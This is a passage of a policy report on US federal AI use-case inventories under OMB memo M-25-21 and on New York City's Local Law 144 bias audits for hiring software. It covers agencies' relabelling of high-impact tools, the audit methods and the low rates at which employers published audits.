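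Fewer than three in ten of the uses listed in the 2025 inventory were fully deployed. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which rebuilt the list from OMB's data file, counts 1,040 deployed uses, 440 pilots and 1,479 uses still in development or acquisition. Another 314 are retired uses, which OMB requires agencies to list for one more year after they stop. That leaves 338 entries without a stage.

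The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) provides the best evidence of how much of the growth is new AI. A GAO audit published in March 2026 found that the agency's inventory grew from 10 uses in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. The IRS had started 84 of the 126 within the previous three years, so most of the growth was new AI. But it had begun 43 uses before August 2022 that did not appear in its internal inventory until 2023 or later. Some of those were probably exempt from the first list as research or sensitive work, but the list was still a poor guide to how much AI work was under way.

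Agencies labelled 445 of the 3,611 uses (about 12 percent) as high-impact, including 215 at the VA. In 2024, agencies had put roughly 16 percent of their uses in the older category for effects on rights or safety. The two categories are defined differently, so the lower share alone does not prove that agencies became more lenient in classifying their uses.

### What the public lists leave out

OMB let agencies report the twenty everyday uses collectively because agencies could not list every instance of AI in commercial software. Agencies must still certify each year that they have such uses. Collective reporting is a reasonable way to stop thousands of trivial entries from burying the important ones, but it makes the inventory total a poor measure of how widely federal employees use AI.

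Agencies do not always choose the AI they use. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) distinguishes acquisitions that agencies direct from those that vendors drive. A vendor can add an AI feature to software that an agency has licensed for years, and the staff who compile the inventory may not hear of it unless the vendor announces it. OMB requires agencies to list AI that is embedded in other systems or supplied by third parties, and the IRS inventory, for example, includes automatic meeting summaries in Microsoft Teams. But an agency can report only the tools it knows about, as with New York City's facade inspectors.

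Agencies may also keep some uses off the public version of the list. In December 2024 the IRS published 49 uses, while its internal inventory had 107. By June 2025, it had marked 65 of its 126 uses as sensitive or as research that it did not have to report. GAO did not treat these omissions as breaches, but it found faults in the internal list, which should have been complete. More than a quarter of the entries did not explain how the use would benefit the agency, and the list omitted several AI tools that officials said the IRS had under contract to help build criminal cases. A project to identify possible insider threats among users of IRS systems began in November 2022 but was not added to the inventory until June 2025. The IRS agreed with all of GAO's recommendations.

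EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the DHS inspector general found 66 AI uses on the department's internal inventory that it had left off the public one without formally justifying the exclusion.

In August 2026 Katie Noyes, the FBI's chief AI officer, told a conference that the bureau had 139 approved uses of AI. The inventory it had posted in January listed 50. A spokesperson quoted in FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) said the next annual inventory would include the additional approvals. The bureau had also more than doubled its listed uses the year before, so rapid growth, rather than concealment, is a plausible explanation for the gap. Some of the 139 may be national security uses that it does not have to list. Outsiders cannot currently tell how many uses fall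 into each group, and the next inventory may not show this either.

The Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026, according to FedScoop, more than five years after the executive order. In May, GAO recommended that the agency establish policies to make sure it files every year.

### The deadline of 3 April 2026

M-25-21 gave agencies a year to put its safeguards in place for every high-impact use. Before deploying a tool, an agency must test it in a way that reflects how it will perform in real use. The agency must also write an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, expected benefit, data quality, costs, and effects on privacy and civil rights, and an official must sign to accept the risk. After deployment, the agency must monitor the tool for harm, train the staff who operate it and keep suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, people affected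 by a decision must be able to get a timely human review and appeal, and users and the public must be able to give feedback. Agencies had to stop using any tool that did not meet these requirements by the deadline.

An agency could lawfully avoid some or all of this work. Its chief AI officer could waive a requirement for a particular tool if meeting it would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency could also run the tool as a pilot if the pilot was limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer had certified it, and people could opt out where possible. Or the agency could decide that the tool was not high-impact.

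Waivers require the most paperwork. The chief AI officer must assess the specific system, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary with the justification. Agencies almost never used waivers. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found 20 compliance plans, which explain how agencies will follow the memo. Seventeen described a waiver process, but none confirmed that the agency had approved a waiver. Nine of the roughly two dozen largest agencies had published neither a plan nor the AI strategy that was due at the same time.

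After the deadline passed, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The VA had completed all nine of the inventory's risk-management fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. Its new list had one high-impact tool, which removes personal information from documents.

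Other agencies had made less progress than their statements suggested. A NASA spokesperson said that the agency's only high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but NASA's inventory showed that its monitoring protocols and independent review were incomplete. The State Department had retired one high-impact pilot, and its two remaining high-impact uses had no information about an appeal process. The EPA's only deployed high-impact use had not met all the requirements. GSA said it had not needed to terminate anything, but its inventory did not label uses by risk, so readers could not check this.

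Five departments neither answered FedScoop nor posted an update: Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services. Justice and Health and Human Services together had 761 of the 3,611 uses on the national list. A department with an old inventory could still have carried out and documented the safeguards by the memo's deadline, because that deadline did not cover publication. OMB separately told agencies to update their public lists "as appropriate".

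Much of the government shut down for 43 days in the autumn of 2025, and DHS was under another, partial shutdown when the deadline passed. The second shutdown had lasted more than 50 days by the time FedScoop published its findings. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, did not accept the shutdowns as an excuse, since agencies had known the date for a year. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a technology policy nonprofit, pointed out that agencies had been working on very similar requirements since March 2024.

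Even a complete entry gives the public limited information. Seven of the nine risk-management fields are multiple-choice questions, such as whether the agency has tested the tool or set up an appeal process, and an eighth lists options for how the agency sought feedback. Only the ninth, on potential impacts, calls for a written answer. Like New York City's form, the federal one has no field for a tool's accuracy or error rates, so an agency can report that it tested a tool without disclosing whether the tool passed.

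### Which changes of label were right

Several agencies reduced their obligations by changing entries in their inventories. The Department of Energy relabelled two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot for Microsoft 365 and Copilot Studio, as not high-impact. The EPA did the same with an AI-powered records management system. The VA reclassified four deployed high-impact uses as either retired or pre-deployment, a stage at which the safeguards are not yet due.

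The memo partly supports the first two. According to a footnote, AI can play a part in a sensitive process without being high-impact, as long as its output is not a principal basis for the decision. Copilot is a general office assistant, and OMB's list of everyday uses includes drafting documents and generating code. The Oak Ridge decision was therefore probably correct, unless staff had built something more consequential with Copilot Studio, a tool for making custom assistants. Energy may not have needed to list these uses at all, because contractors run the laboratory and the memo's definition of an agency excludes government-owned facilities that contractors operate. The EPA's change also seems reasonable if the system only sorts files, but it would be harder to defend if the system decided which records the agency destroys or withholds.

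Under the memo, agencies must retire any tool that doesn't meet the requirements. Moving a tool back to an earlier stage is also proper if employees have stopped using it. The VA's four changes could all be correct, but an inventory records only the stage the agency reports, and nobody outside the department can see whether the software is still running.

The changes at DHS are more doubtful. Its January 2026 inventory listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but "determined not", according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One of the 46 was ELITE, software from the data company Palantir that gives Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers addresses extracted from records such as warrants. DHS argued that ELITE's output was limited to addresses and was not a principal basis for any significant decision.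 That may be true of the decision to arrest somebody, but it is less obviously true of the decision about where to look for them. For most of the 46, DHS similarly said that the technology only played a supporting role.

The memo does not specify how large a role AI must play in a decision for the use to count as high-impact. A use can be high-impact even when a human oversees the decision, so an officer's review is not enough to exempt a tool. But the presumption that a use is high-impact applies only to AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision, so an agency can escape both the presumption and the definition by arguing that its tool does not play that role.

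A change of label also leaves less evidence than a waiver. The memo requires agencies to publish a summary and justification for each determination and each waiver, but OMB's later instructions set a deadline and procedure only for waivers, and their list of inventory fields has no space for the reasons behind a label. Agencies that wanted to avoid a safeguard therefore had little reason to choose a waiver. The Energy Department's inventory had one, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that had not been independently reviewed, but the department did not need it because it had labelled the tool as not high-impact.

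### What the late agencies published

DHS posted its update in July, more than three months after the deadline. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department had filled in most of the safeguard fields that were missing for its high-impact uses in the January version, but had also made several changes that reduced the information on its list.

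Customs and Border Protection (CBP) downgraded its "Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity" tool to presumed high-impact but determined not to be, gave no reason, and erased its earlier risk-management answers. DHS did give a reason for downgrading the "Consular Consolidated Database", which it described as an advanced search function for visa applicants' data. Immigration officers use the tool, which includes facial recognition, to detect fraud when screening applications. The memo's list of uses presumed high-impact includes both biometric identification in law enforcement and risk assessments of people seeking entry, so DHS needed a strong explanation. Critics can at least dispute the reason DHS gave, whereas nobody can assess CBP's unexplained downgrade.

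ICE moved its licence-plate capture and analysis tool, operational since September 2025, back to the pilot stage, also without explanation. It deleted the safeguard fields, all of which had read "in-progress". The relabelling would be legitimate if ICE had reduced the programme to a small, short trial. But the memo asks agencies to apply the safeguards to pilots where practicable and to let people opt out when possible, and drivers can hardly opt out of a camera that reads their plates. Of the changes agencies made around the deadline, this one is the hardest to reconcile with the rules.

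Other changes made the list more accurate. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) reclassified its "Answer Engine" screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards, though it marked the appeal process as not applicable. ICE changed its entry for a translation tool from pre-deployment to deployed, named the vendor and described the risks. The new entry gave June 2025 as the start date, so ICE had used a high-impact tool in immigration interviews for about a year before the public list showed it as deployed.

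The best-known tool on the list is Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration agents use to photograph people and match their faces against government databases. Agents had been using the app since May 2025, but in January ICE had not finished its impact assessment, set up monitoring or established an appeal process. According to EconoTimes, a later version of the inventory lists the monitoring protocols as sufficient. It includes no monitoring results or error rate. According to the entry, ICE does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which CBP operates.

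EconoTimes also reports that GAO had found in February that the January inventory contained the required information. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's own minimal transparency standards. An inventory can contain the required information and still be an example of thin compliance if the public can't judge the tools from it. GAO was checking for the required information, while the critics wanted to know whether the public could judge the tools, so they disagree less than it seems.

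The Justice Department had still not posted an update in August, although some other late agencies had. When the department published its inventory in January, none of the FBI's nine deployed high-impact uses had completed its safeguards. Eight of the nine run on systems from vendors that the bureau did not name, according to FedScoop. The department's other divisions with high-impact uses were also still working on the requirements. MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reports that the department called the inventory incomplete and said it had withheld some information because of legal restrictions on sharing.

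FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reports that a new DHS policy in October 2026 allows the department's chief AI officer to waive any requirement in its AI directive, including the list of prohibited uses. OMB's safeguards, which have narrower grounds for waivers, still apply. But OMB requires agencies to report only waivers of its own minimum practices, so waivers of the department's internal prohibitions may never appear in the inventory.

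### What repetition has achieved

The inventories have improved since 2022, despite these faults. FedScoop, which has followed them from the start, describes the early versions as full of inconsistencies, delays and errors, and finds the 2024 edition generally better. That year the Biden administration published the government-wide list as a single file on the code-sharing site GitHub, so outsiders could compare agencies without visiting dozens of websites. DHS also chose to reveal as much as it could about its uses in 2024, even where it had to leave out some details. But OMB later stopped publishing its instructions to agencies, and FedScoop had to obtain them independently.

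The mandate has also benefited the agencies. The IRS made its first list in 2022 only because the government required a public one, and then created an internal inventory to track AI across the agency. GAO later used that inventory, which might not have existed without the mandate, to find the missing tools and empty fields.

Outsiders have used the public lists in similar ways. *Five Findings from an Analysis* (Shah, 2025) describes work by Just Futures Law and Mijente, two advocacy groups that began researching DHS's use of AI in early 2024 and later analysed its inventory. Journalists at 404 Media had reported on Mobile Fortify before it appeared on any list, and the January inventory showed which safeguards the app lacked. FedScoop could see that CBP had removed its answers only because the January version was still available for comparison. Tom Bowman, a lawyer at CDT who criticised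 many of the July changes, gave DHS credit for revising its inventory within the year at all.

This kind of scrutiny depends on a few persistent readers. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* reports that most descriptions in the 2025 inventory are only a sentence long and that agencies almost never consult the public. It also says most people wouldn't find the list unless they regularly read FedScoop or watched OMB's GitHub account.

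The deadline may also have led agencies to stop using some tools. Between January and July, ICE retired two high-impact tools. One was the "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their cases were pending. The other was an AI tool for screening job applicants' resumes that ICE had introduced only in January. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher, guessed that the score had not worked as ICE intended. There is no public record of whether the safeguards played a part in either decision.

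Future resume screeners may not need the same safeguards. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets civil service hiring policy, advised agencies that AI that helps evaluate applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). M-25-21, however, presumes that AI used for pre-employment screening is high-impact. An agency that follows the new advice would still list its screening tool, but it could leave all nine risk-management fields blank.

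## 2020–2023: New York City writes a bias-audit law for hiring tools

Local Law 144, New York City's law on hiring software, also led to a long dispute over which tools the law should cover. The City Council wrote a broad definition in 2021. Over the next 17 months DCWP, the city department that enforces the law, narrowed the definition so far that an employer can score every applicant with software and still reasonably conclude that the law does not apply.

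### From bill to enforcement

AGORA dates the original bill to 27 February 2020. The amended text, New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A*, is time-stamped 1 November 2021, and the Council passed it nine days later. Two days after the vote, CDT, a technology policy nonprofit, called the bill "once-promising but deeply flawed" in the title of an article. Mayor de Blasio neither signed nor vetoed the bill, as with the task-force law four years earlier.

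The law took effect on 1 January 2023, but DCWP was still writing the rules. It had published drafts in September and December 2022, and it held a hearing on each. It published the final version on 6 April 2023. At the same time, it moved the start of enforcement from 15 April to 5 July, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York City Issues Final Rule on AI Bias Audit Law* (2023).

New York City Council's *A Local Law to amend the administrative code* (2021) requires a yearly independent audit, a public summary and advance notice to candidates. The summary must include the date the employer began using the tool, and the notice must name the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

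The statute says the notice must allow a candidate to request "an alternative selection process or accommodation", but DCWP's rules don't require the employer to provide an alternative process. Employers can also meet the notice requirement by posting a general notice on their careers page. Once that notice has been up for ten business days, DCWP lets them use the tool on applicants for any job, including jobs they advertise later.

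Penalties add up daily, at up to $500 for the first violation and $1,500 for each later one, so using an unaudited tool for 30 days could cost an employer up to $44,000. Each failure to notify a candidate is a separate violation, so a large employer could owe much more. An employer faces these penalties only if somebody establishes that the law covers its tool.

### "Substantially assist or replace"

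The statute covers any process derived from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" that produces a score, classification or recommendation used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". When the law passed, Littler, a law firm that represents employers, described this scope as "broad". In ordinary English, a score can substantially assist a recruiter who also reads resumes and holds interviews.

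DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the phrase much more narrowly. It covers only cases where the employer relies "solely" on the output, gives it more weight "than any other criterion in the set", or uses it to "overrule" other conclusions, including human decisions.

A recruiter might see a software score beside each applicant's resume, work history and questionnaire answers, and then pick whom to interview. The recruiter considers other factors, so the first test is not met. Nobody has assigned weights, so the employer can say that the score does not outweigh everything else. The recruiter does not use the score to overrule an earlier conclusion, because there was none. The employer can therefore decide that it needs no audit, even if the recruiter almost always picks the applicants with the highest scores.

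The law can still cover an employer when a person makes the final hire. DCWP's example of a covered tool screens resumes at an early stage, and software that rejects applicants before anyone reads their applications would meet the first test. To fall outside the law, the employer has to be able to say that a person weighs other factors at the stage where it uses the tool, but the rules do not require it to keep a record of this. BSA, a software trade association, asked whether a company would need evidence that its tool was out of scope. The draft rule did not address the question, which BSA took to mean no, and the final rule does not address it either.

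The weight-based test also gives odd results. A score that counts for 49 percent of a decision is not covered if an interview counts for the other 51 percent, but a score that counts for 20 percent is covered if eight other factors count for 10 percent each. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) pointed out that an employer could split a decision equally between two tools and neither would be covered, even though software would make the whole decision.

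Two other definitions narrow the law further. The law covers only software that at least partly identifies its own inputs and their relative importance, which excludes any formula whose inputs and weights people chose, no matter how many applicants the formula rejects. The law also defines a "candidate" as someone who has applied for a specific position, so an employer needs no audit or notice to use a tool that searches a resume bank or decides whom to invite to apply.

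### What the commenters wanted

DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* collects responses to the second draft. The first draft covered a tool if its output served to "overrule or modify" other conclusions. The second draft removed "or modify", which DCWP said was meant to give the definition more focus.

Business groups wanted the rule to be narrower still. The US Chamber of Commerce asked DCWP to keep only the first test, under which the employer relies solely on the software. A client of the law firm Gibson Dunn wanted the second test to cover only outputs weighted "substantially more" than any other criterion, and asked for an exemption for tools that sort or filter applicants. The client noted that the statute already exempts spreadsheets. The Society for Human Resource Management asked for exemptions for skill-screening and personality tests, which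 were among the tools critics most wanted audited.

Employers also had practical complaints. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 jobs in a year. In a comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, it objected that a ten-day wait would prolong staff shortages. The job site Indeed estimated that the country had about 200 qualified bias auditors. Like several other companies, it wanted employers to be allowed to use their own staff as auditors if those staff had not worked on the tool. BSA thought publishing the ratios might discourage applicants from the groups that a tool selected least often.

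The NYCLU, CDT and Data & Society asked DCWP to return to the statute's wording. Data & Society, which later helped count the published audits, suspected that very few employers had a system that would meet the proposed definition. Jennifer Gutiérrez, who chaired the Council's technology committee, feared that the city was "gutting much of the original intent of this law". Several auditing firms agreed. They stood to gain from a broader law, but they also knew how employers used these products. One of them, BABL AI, said employers very rarely used a tool in any of the three ways the definition covered.

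Before the rules were final, some software vendors were telling customers that the law did not cover their products. The New York Staffing Association, an employers' group, said a number of vendors had taken this position, and it asked DCWP to let employers rely on a vendor's word. ForHumanity, a charity that writes audit criteria, was on the other side of the debate but also reported that vendors were already using the draft language to avoid the law.

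| Request | Mainly from | In the final rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the statute's wording or restore "or modify" | Civil-rights groups, worker-side lawyers, auditing firms | No |
| Narrow the three tests further | Business groups | No |
| Let uninvolved employees act as auditors | Business groups, software companies | No |
| Publish a general statement instead of ratios | US Chamber, BSA | No |
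| Stop requiring that developers cross-validate a model for it to count | BABL AI, HireVue (an interview-software vendor) | Yes |
| Publish the number of applicants behind each scoring rate | BABL AI, CDT | Yes |
| Let auditors leave out very small groups | Auditors, vendors, retailers | Yes, below 2 percent |

Business groups did not get most of the requests in the table, but they needed few of them because the three narrow tests had been in the rules since the first draft. An employer whose tool meets none of the three is exempt from the audit requirements. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls the law the most developed audit mandate and reports that only nineteen audits linked to it appeared in its first six months.

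### Calculating an impact ratio

The basic audit is simple for an employer that accepts that the law applies. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and the tool selects 40 from the first group and 30 from the second. The selection rates are 0.40 and 0.30. The impact ratio is a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate, so the second group's ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. In US employment practice, a ratio below the benchmark of four-fifths, or 0.80, is a sign that a selection method may discriminate.

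The auditor must calculate these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. The summary must also include the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.75 must publish that figure and may keep using the tool, as it could with a ratio of 0.20. In DCWP's own example, an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. DCWP does not enforce anti-discrimination law and refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

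A ratio of 0.75 does not prove bias either. If both groups had the same underlying chance of selection, two samples of 100 applicants would still differ by ten or more selections about one time in six. With 1,000 applicants in each group, chance alone would almost never produce rates of 40 and 30 percent. The rules do not require the auditor to test for this, but a reader who knows some statistics can do so using the published applicant numbers.

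The rules also do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process around it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software, showed that this choice can change the result. If a tool and the human stage after it each have an impact ratio of 0.81, each passes the four-fifths test, but their combined ratio is 0.81 × 0.81 = 0.66, which fails.

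### Scores, small groups and pooled data

Many tools give each applicant a score instead of selecting anyone. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants, calculates the share of each group that scored above it, and divides each share by the highest share. In the "culture fit" example, 54.3 percent of the 92 men and 44.7 percent of the 76 women scored above the median, so the women's ratio is 0.82.

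The first draft had compared average scores instead. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued in *Local Law 144* that neither method can reliably detect bias, because each misses differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Indeed gave DCWP an example in which two groups had almost equal median scores, 50.8 and 48.5. The ratio between the groups was 0.955 at the median but fell to 0.214 if the employer took only people who scored above 70.

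Auditing only at the median is a serious flaw because employers with many applicants choose from the top scorers. NYU Langone had about 29 applications for each post. If it interviewed five people per post, it would pick roughly the top 17 percent, and an audit at the median would reveal little about who they were. Credo AI suggested that auditors also report ratios at the 75th, 90th and 95th percentiles, which would need no extra data, but DCWP kept only the median.

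An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for a group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, but the summary must still give the reason, the group's size and its selection or scoring rate, so a reader can work out the ratio. A percentage is a poor guide to whether a group is too small to measure. An auditor with data on 100,000 applicants could leave out a group of 1,900, which is large enough for a reliable figure. The "culture fit" example has 168 applicants, so its four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men are just above the cutoff. Three of them scored above the median, which gave them a ratio of 1.00. If only two had, the ratio would have been 0.67.

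Audits must normally use historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool. Several employers can pool their records in one audit. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. ADP, a payroll and hiring software company with over a million customers, welcomed pooling because separate audits would burden small businesses.

Pooling can also hide a bad result. Suppose the employer with the ratio of 0.75 joins nine others of the same size that each select 40 out of 100 in each group. The pool then has 400 selections out of 1,000 in the first group and 390 out of 1,000 in the second, a ratio of 0.975. All ten employers can publish that figure. CDT asked DCWP to allow other employers' data only as a supplement and to make auditors report each employer's own data separately. The final rule does neither, and even an employer with three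 years of ample data may choose the pooled audit.

If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data but must explain where it came from. DCWP has not defined statistical significance or set standards for test data, and it does not approve auditors. It forbids auditors to use software to guess applicants' race or sex. That prevents one source of error, but employers that never asked for this information have little choice except to use test data or other employers' records.

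### What the audit leaves out

The required calculations cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so an employer can publish a complete audit of a tool that rejects most applicants over 50 or most applicants with a disability. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) lists demographic inclusiveness among the areas where the law needs attention. The writers' company, Eticas, built software to automate these audits. DCWP could have gone further, because the statute says an audit "shall include but not be limited to" testing for unequal impact by sex and race. Data & Society accepted the federal categories as a minimum but wanted auditors to check for other biases that a tool's inputs made likely. It cited a test by journalists in which a video-interview product gave different personality results when a candidate wore glasses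 or a headscarf.

The audit also does not test whether the tool can identify good employees. With enough applicants, software that picked at random would have impact ratios close to 1.00. Julia Stoyanovich, who had served on the city's earlier task force, urged DCWP to require evidence that tools work. She and her colleagues had tested two products that infer personality from job applications, Humantic AI and Crystal. Crystal often gave the same resume a different personality profile when they submitted it as plain text instead of a PDF. Humantic AI gave the same person different profiles from a resume and a LinkedIn page.

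## 2023–2026: What employers posted and what the city checked

DCWP began enforcing Local Law 144 on 5 July 2023, and several groups searched for the audits that employers now had to post. By early August, researchers from Cornell and Data & Society had found 19, of which 14 came from employers and five from software vendors, which the law does not cover. In September, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* reported results for only five companies, even with tips from lawyers and auditors. The city had no list against which to check either count.

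### A search by 155 students

For *Null Compliance*, the Cornell and Data & Society researchers then ran a larger search to see what a determined job applicant could find. They recruited 155 students from a Cornell lecture course to search in return for extra credit. The list of employers started with those that had hired Cornell's 2021 and 2022 graduates. The researchers added the country's top 100 internship providers and the employers whose audits they already knew of, removed companies far from New York, and drew 391 at random from the remaining 511.

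After an hour's training, each student looked for one employer's audit and candidate notice, and later for those of three more. The searches ran from 24 October to 9 November 2023. Students had up to 30 minutes to search each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants. They recorded anything that might count, and the researchers checked these records. Consumer Reports also emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything. Twenty-six replied, and two supplied audits that the students had not found.

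| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5.2%) | 12 (4.5%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3.2%) | 1 (0.8%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (4.6%) | 13 (3.3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. Most of the others had posted an audit but no notice, which is lawful if they notify candidates by email. That leaves two with a notice but no audit. An employer that posts a notice has accepted that the law covers its tool, so these two are the study's closest cases to a visible breach, although their audits may have been online somewhere the students did not look.

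The 4.6 percent may not hold for all employers. Those that recruit at Cornell mostly offer professional jobs, and the researchers warn that shops, warehouses and other parts of the job market may differ. The sample also favoured employers already known to have posted audits. If the random draw was as likely to pick the 14 employers from the summer search as any others, about 11 of them were among the 391. Without those 11, the share with an audit would be about 2 percent.

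Neither percentage is a compliance rate, because of the denominator problem described earlier. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and nobody outside those companies could check. Because of the same uncertainty, the study cannot show whether hiring software in the city has become fairer since 2023.

A missing audit can be a sign that the law worked. One company replied that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs, to comply with the law. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* describes the same reaction. Neither source has data on whether applicants benefited from the change.

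### What an applicant would have found

Students often ran out of time after clicking through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit. Employers put the documents in website footers, careers FAQs, drop-down menus or PDFs. Large companies also publish privacy notices, diversity reports and pay audits, which look much the same to a layperson. Only 31 percent of the documents that students thought might be bias audits were bias audits.

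Several supposed notices were denials. Some employers stated that they did not use automated tools to hire, and others that they did not rely solely on them. The second statement does not show that the law doesn't apply, since sole reliance is only one of DCWP's three tests, but an applicant would probably read it that way.

The researchers concluded that none of the audit reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. The typical report was a PDF that named the auditor, the employer and the vendor, followed by tables of rates and ratios. The law does not require reports to explain even that a lower ratio means a worse result for the group. Only three notices mentioned what kinds of data the tool collected and used.

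### What the published ratios showed

The 18 employers posted 13 different reports, because some customers of the same vendor posted the same document. The researchers argue that each employer needs its own report. But DCWP's rules let employers that pool their records rely on one audit, so identical reports are not necessarily a breach.

Nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports, about 2 percent, were below the four-fifths benchmark of 0.80. (The paper gives the share above the benchmark as 96 percent, which does not quite match.) Employers had used the 2 percent rule for small groups to leave out a fifth of the ratios. Most of the omitted figures were for Indigenous groups. One report, Holistic AI's audit of the property company Lendlease, had no ratios for race or ethnicity.

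The share of ratios that were low doesn't show what share of tools had low ratios. Each report had about 30 ratios on average, so nine low ones could have come from nine of the 13 reports. A later, larger study, described below, found no sign of a breach of the four-fifths rule in most audits, so the low ratios were probably concentrated in a few reports.

Such good results could mean that the tools are fair, that the audits measure badly, or that employers post mainly the favourable audits. The researchers doubted that nearly every employer in their sample used only tools that met the benchmark. The audits' reliance on the median score may also have hidden some differences.

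### Audits that employers kept back

The best evidence of selective posting comes from auditors. Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed some of them for a companion study, *Auditing Work*, published in 2024. According to *Null Compliance*, which involved some of the same researchers, the interviewees said that many and perhaps most automated hiring tools on the market fall short of the four-fifths rule. Several said they had clients who paid for an audit of a covered system and then declined to post it. Using a covered tool without posting its audit breaks the law, so these accounts, if accurate, describe violations. However, they are recollections about unnamed clients, and there is no count of the audits employers withheld.

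The interviewees also had trouble getting the data they needed, because vendors usually hold it. They feared that vague rules would let bad actors choose the data that suited them. An audit can therefore be based on selectively chosen data before the employer decides whether to post it.

A few employers have removed audits after publishing them. One took its audit down before the students began their search, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.80 in two demographic areas. The employer did not reply to the researchers, but it may have removed the audit because it stopped using the tool in New York. Columbia News Service reported that two of the 25 companies that had posted audits later removed them.

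Employers have a legal reason to hide a poor result. Local Law 144 allows a ratio of 0.60, but publishing it gives rejected applicants and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, evidence they could use against the employer. The researchers suggest that lawyers may therefore advise clients that breaking the city's law is safer than complying. They infer this from the incentives and from what auditors told Groves and colleagues, and do not cite any such advice.

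The city's penalties for one unaudited tool could reach almost $550,000 a year. *Null Compliance* argues that a federal or private lawsuit could cost much more, but the settlement it cites was smaller than those penalties. In that case, the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 over software that rejected older applicants. Posting nothing is cheaper only if the employer expects the city not to enforce the law.

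Law firms' public advice is more careful. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) tells employers without an audit to get one. It suggests that those with an audit ask outside lawyers to review it under legal privilege, then fix any gaps before they become liabilities. Privilege normally lets an employer withhold such a review from an opponent in a lawsuit. An employer that follows this advice will comply while keeping its doubts about its audit private.

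### A larger collection of audits

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues tried to collect every audit published under the law. Their paper, *Auditing the Audits*, covers July 2023 to early November 2024. It was presented in June 2025 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching employers' careers pages and privacy policies, job advertisements, auditors' websites and search engines, and comparing their list with those of other researchers.

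The search found 44 reports covering 116 separate audits. Only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had one. The total is still the largest available, and there is no newer full count. Earlier searches counted different things, so the figures in this table do not form a trend.

| Source | Period | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| *Null Compliance*, first search | To early August 2023 | Audits from 14 employers and 5 vendors |
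| Fleischer-Black | To mid-September 2023 | Results of 5 companies |
| *Null Compliance*, main search | October–November 2023 | Audits from 18 of 391 employers |
| Columbia News Service | Undated | 25 companies, 2 of which removed their audits |
| Gerchick and colleagues | July 2023 – November 2024 | 44 reports covering 116 audits |

Preserving the audits was almost as hard as finding them. Some employers and auditors posted the next year's audit at the same web address, which erased the old one. The researchers began saving permanent copies, but they still had to drop one report because its owner removed it from the web before they had checked their data against it. The law requires only the most recent results to be public, so applicants, and any regulator that has kept no copies, cannot see whether a tool has improved or got worse.

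The researchers combined the results in one table, with a row for each group in each audit, and compared audits across tools, auditors and years. They found four main weaknesses: missing demographic data, unclear pooling of data, questionable use of test data, and measures that do not reflect how employers use the tools.

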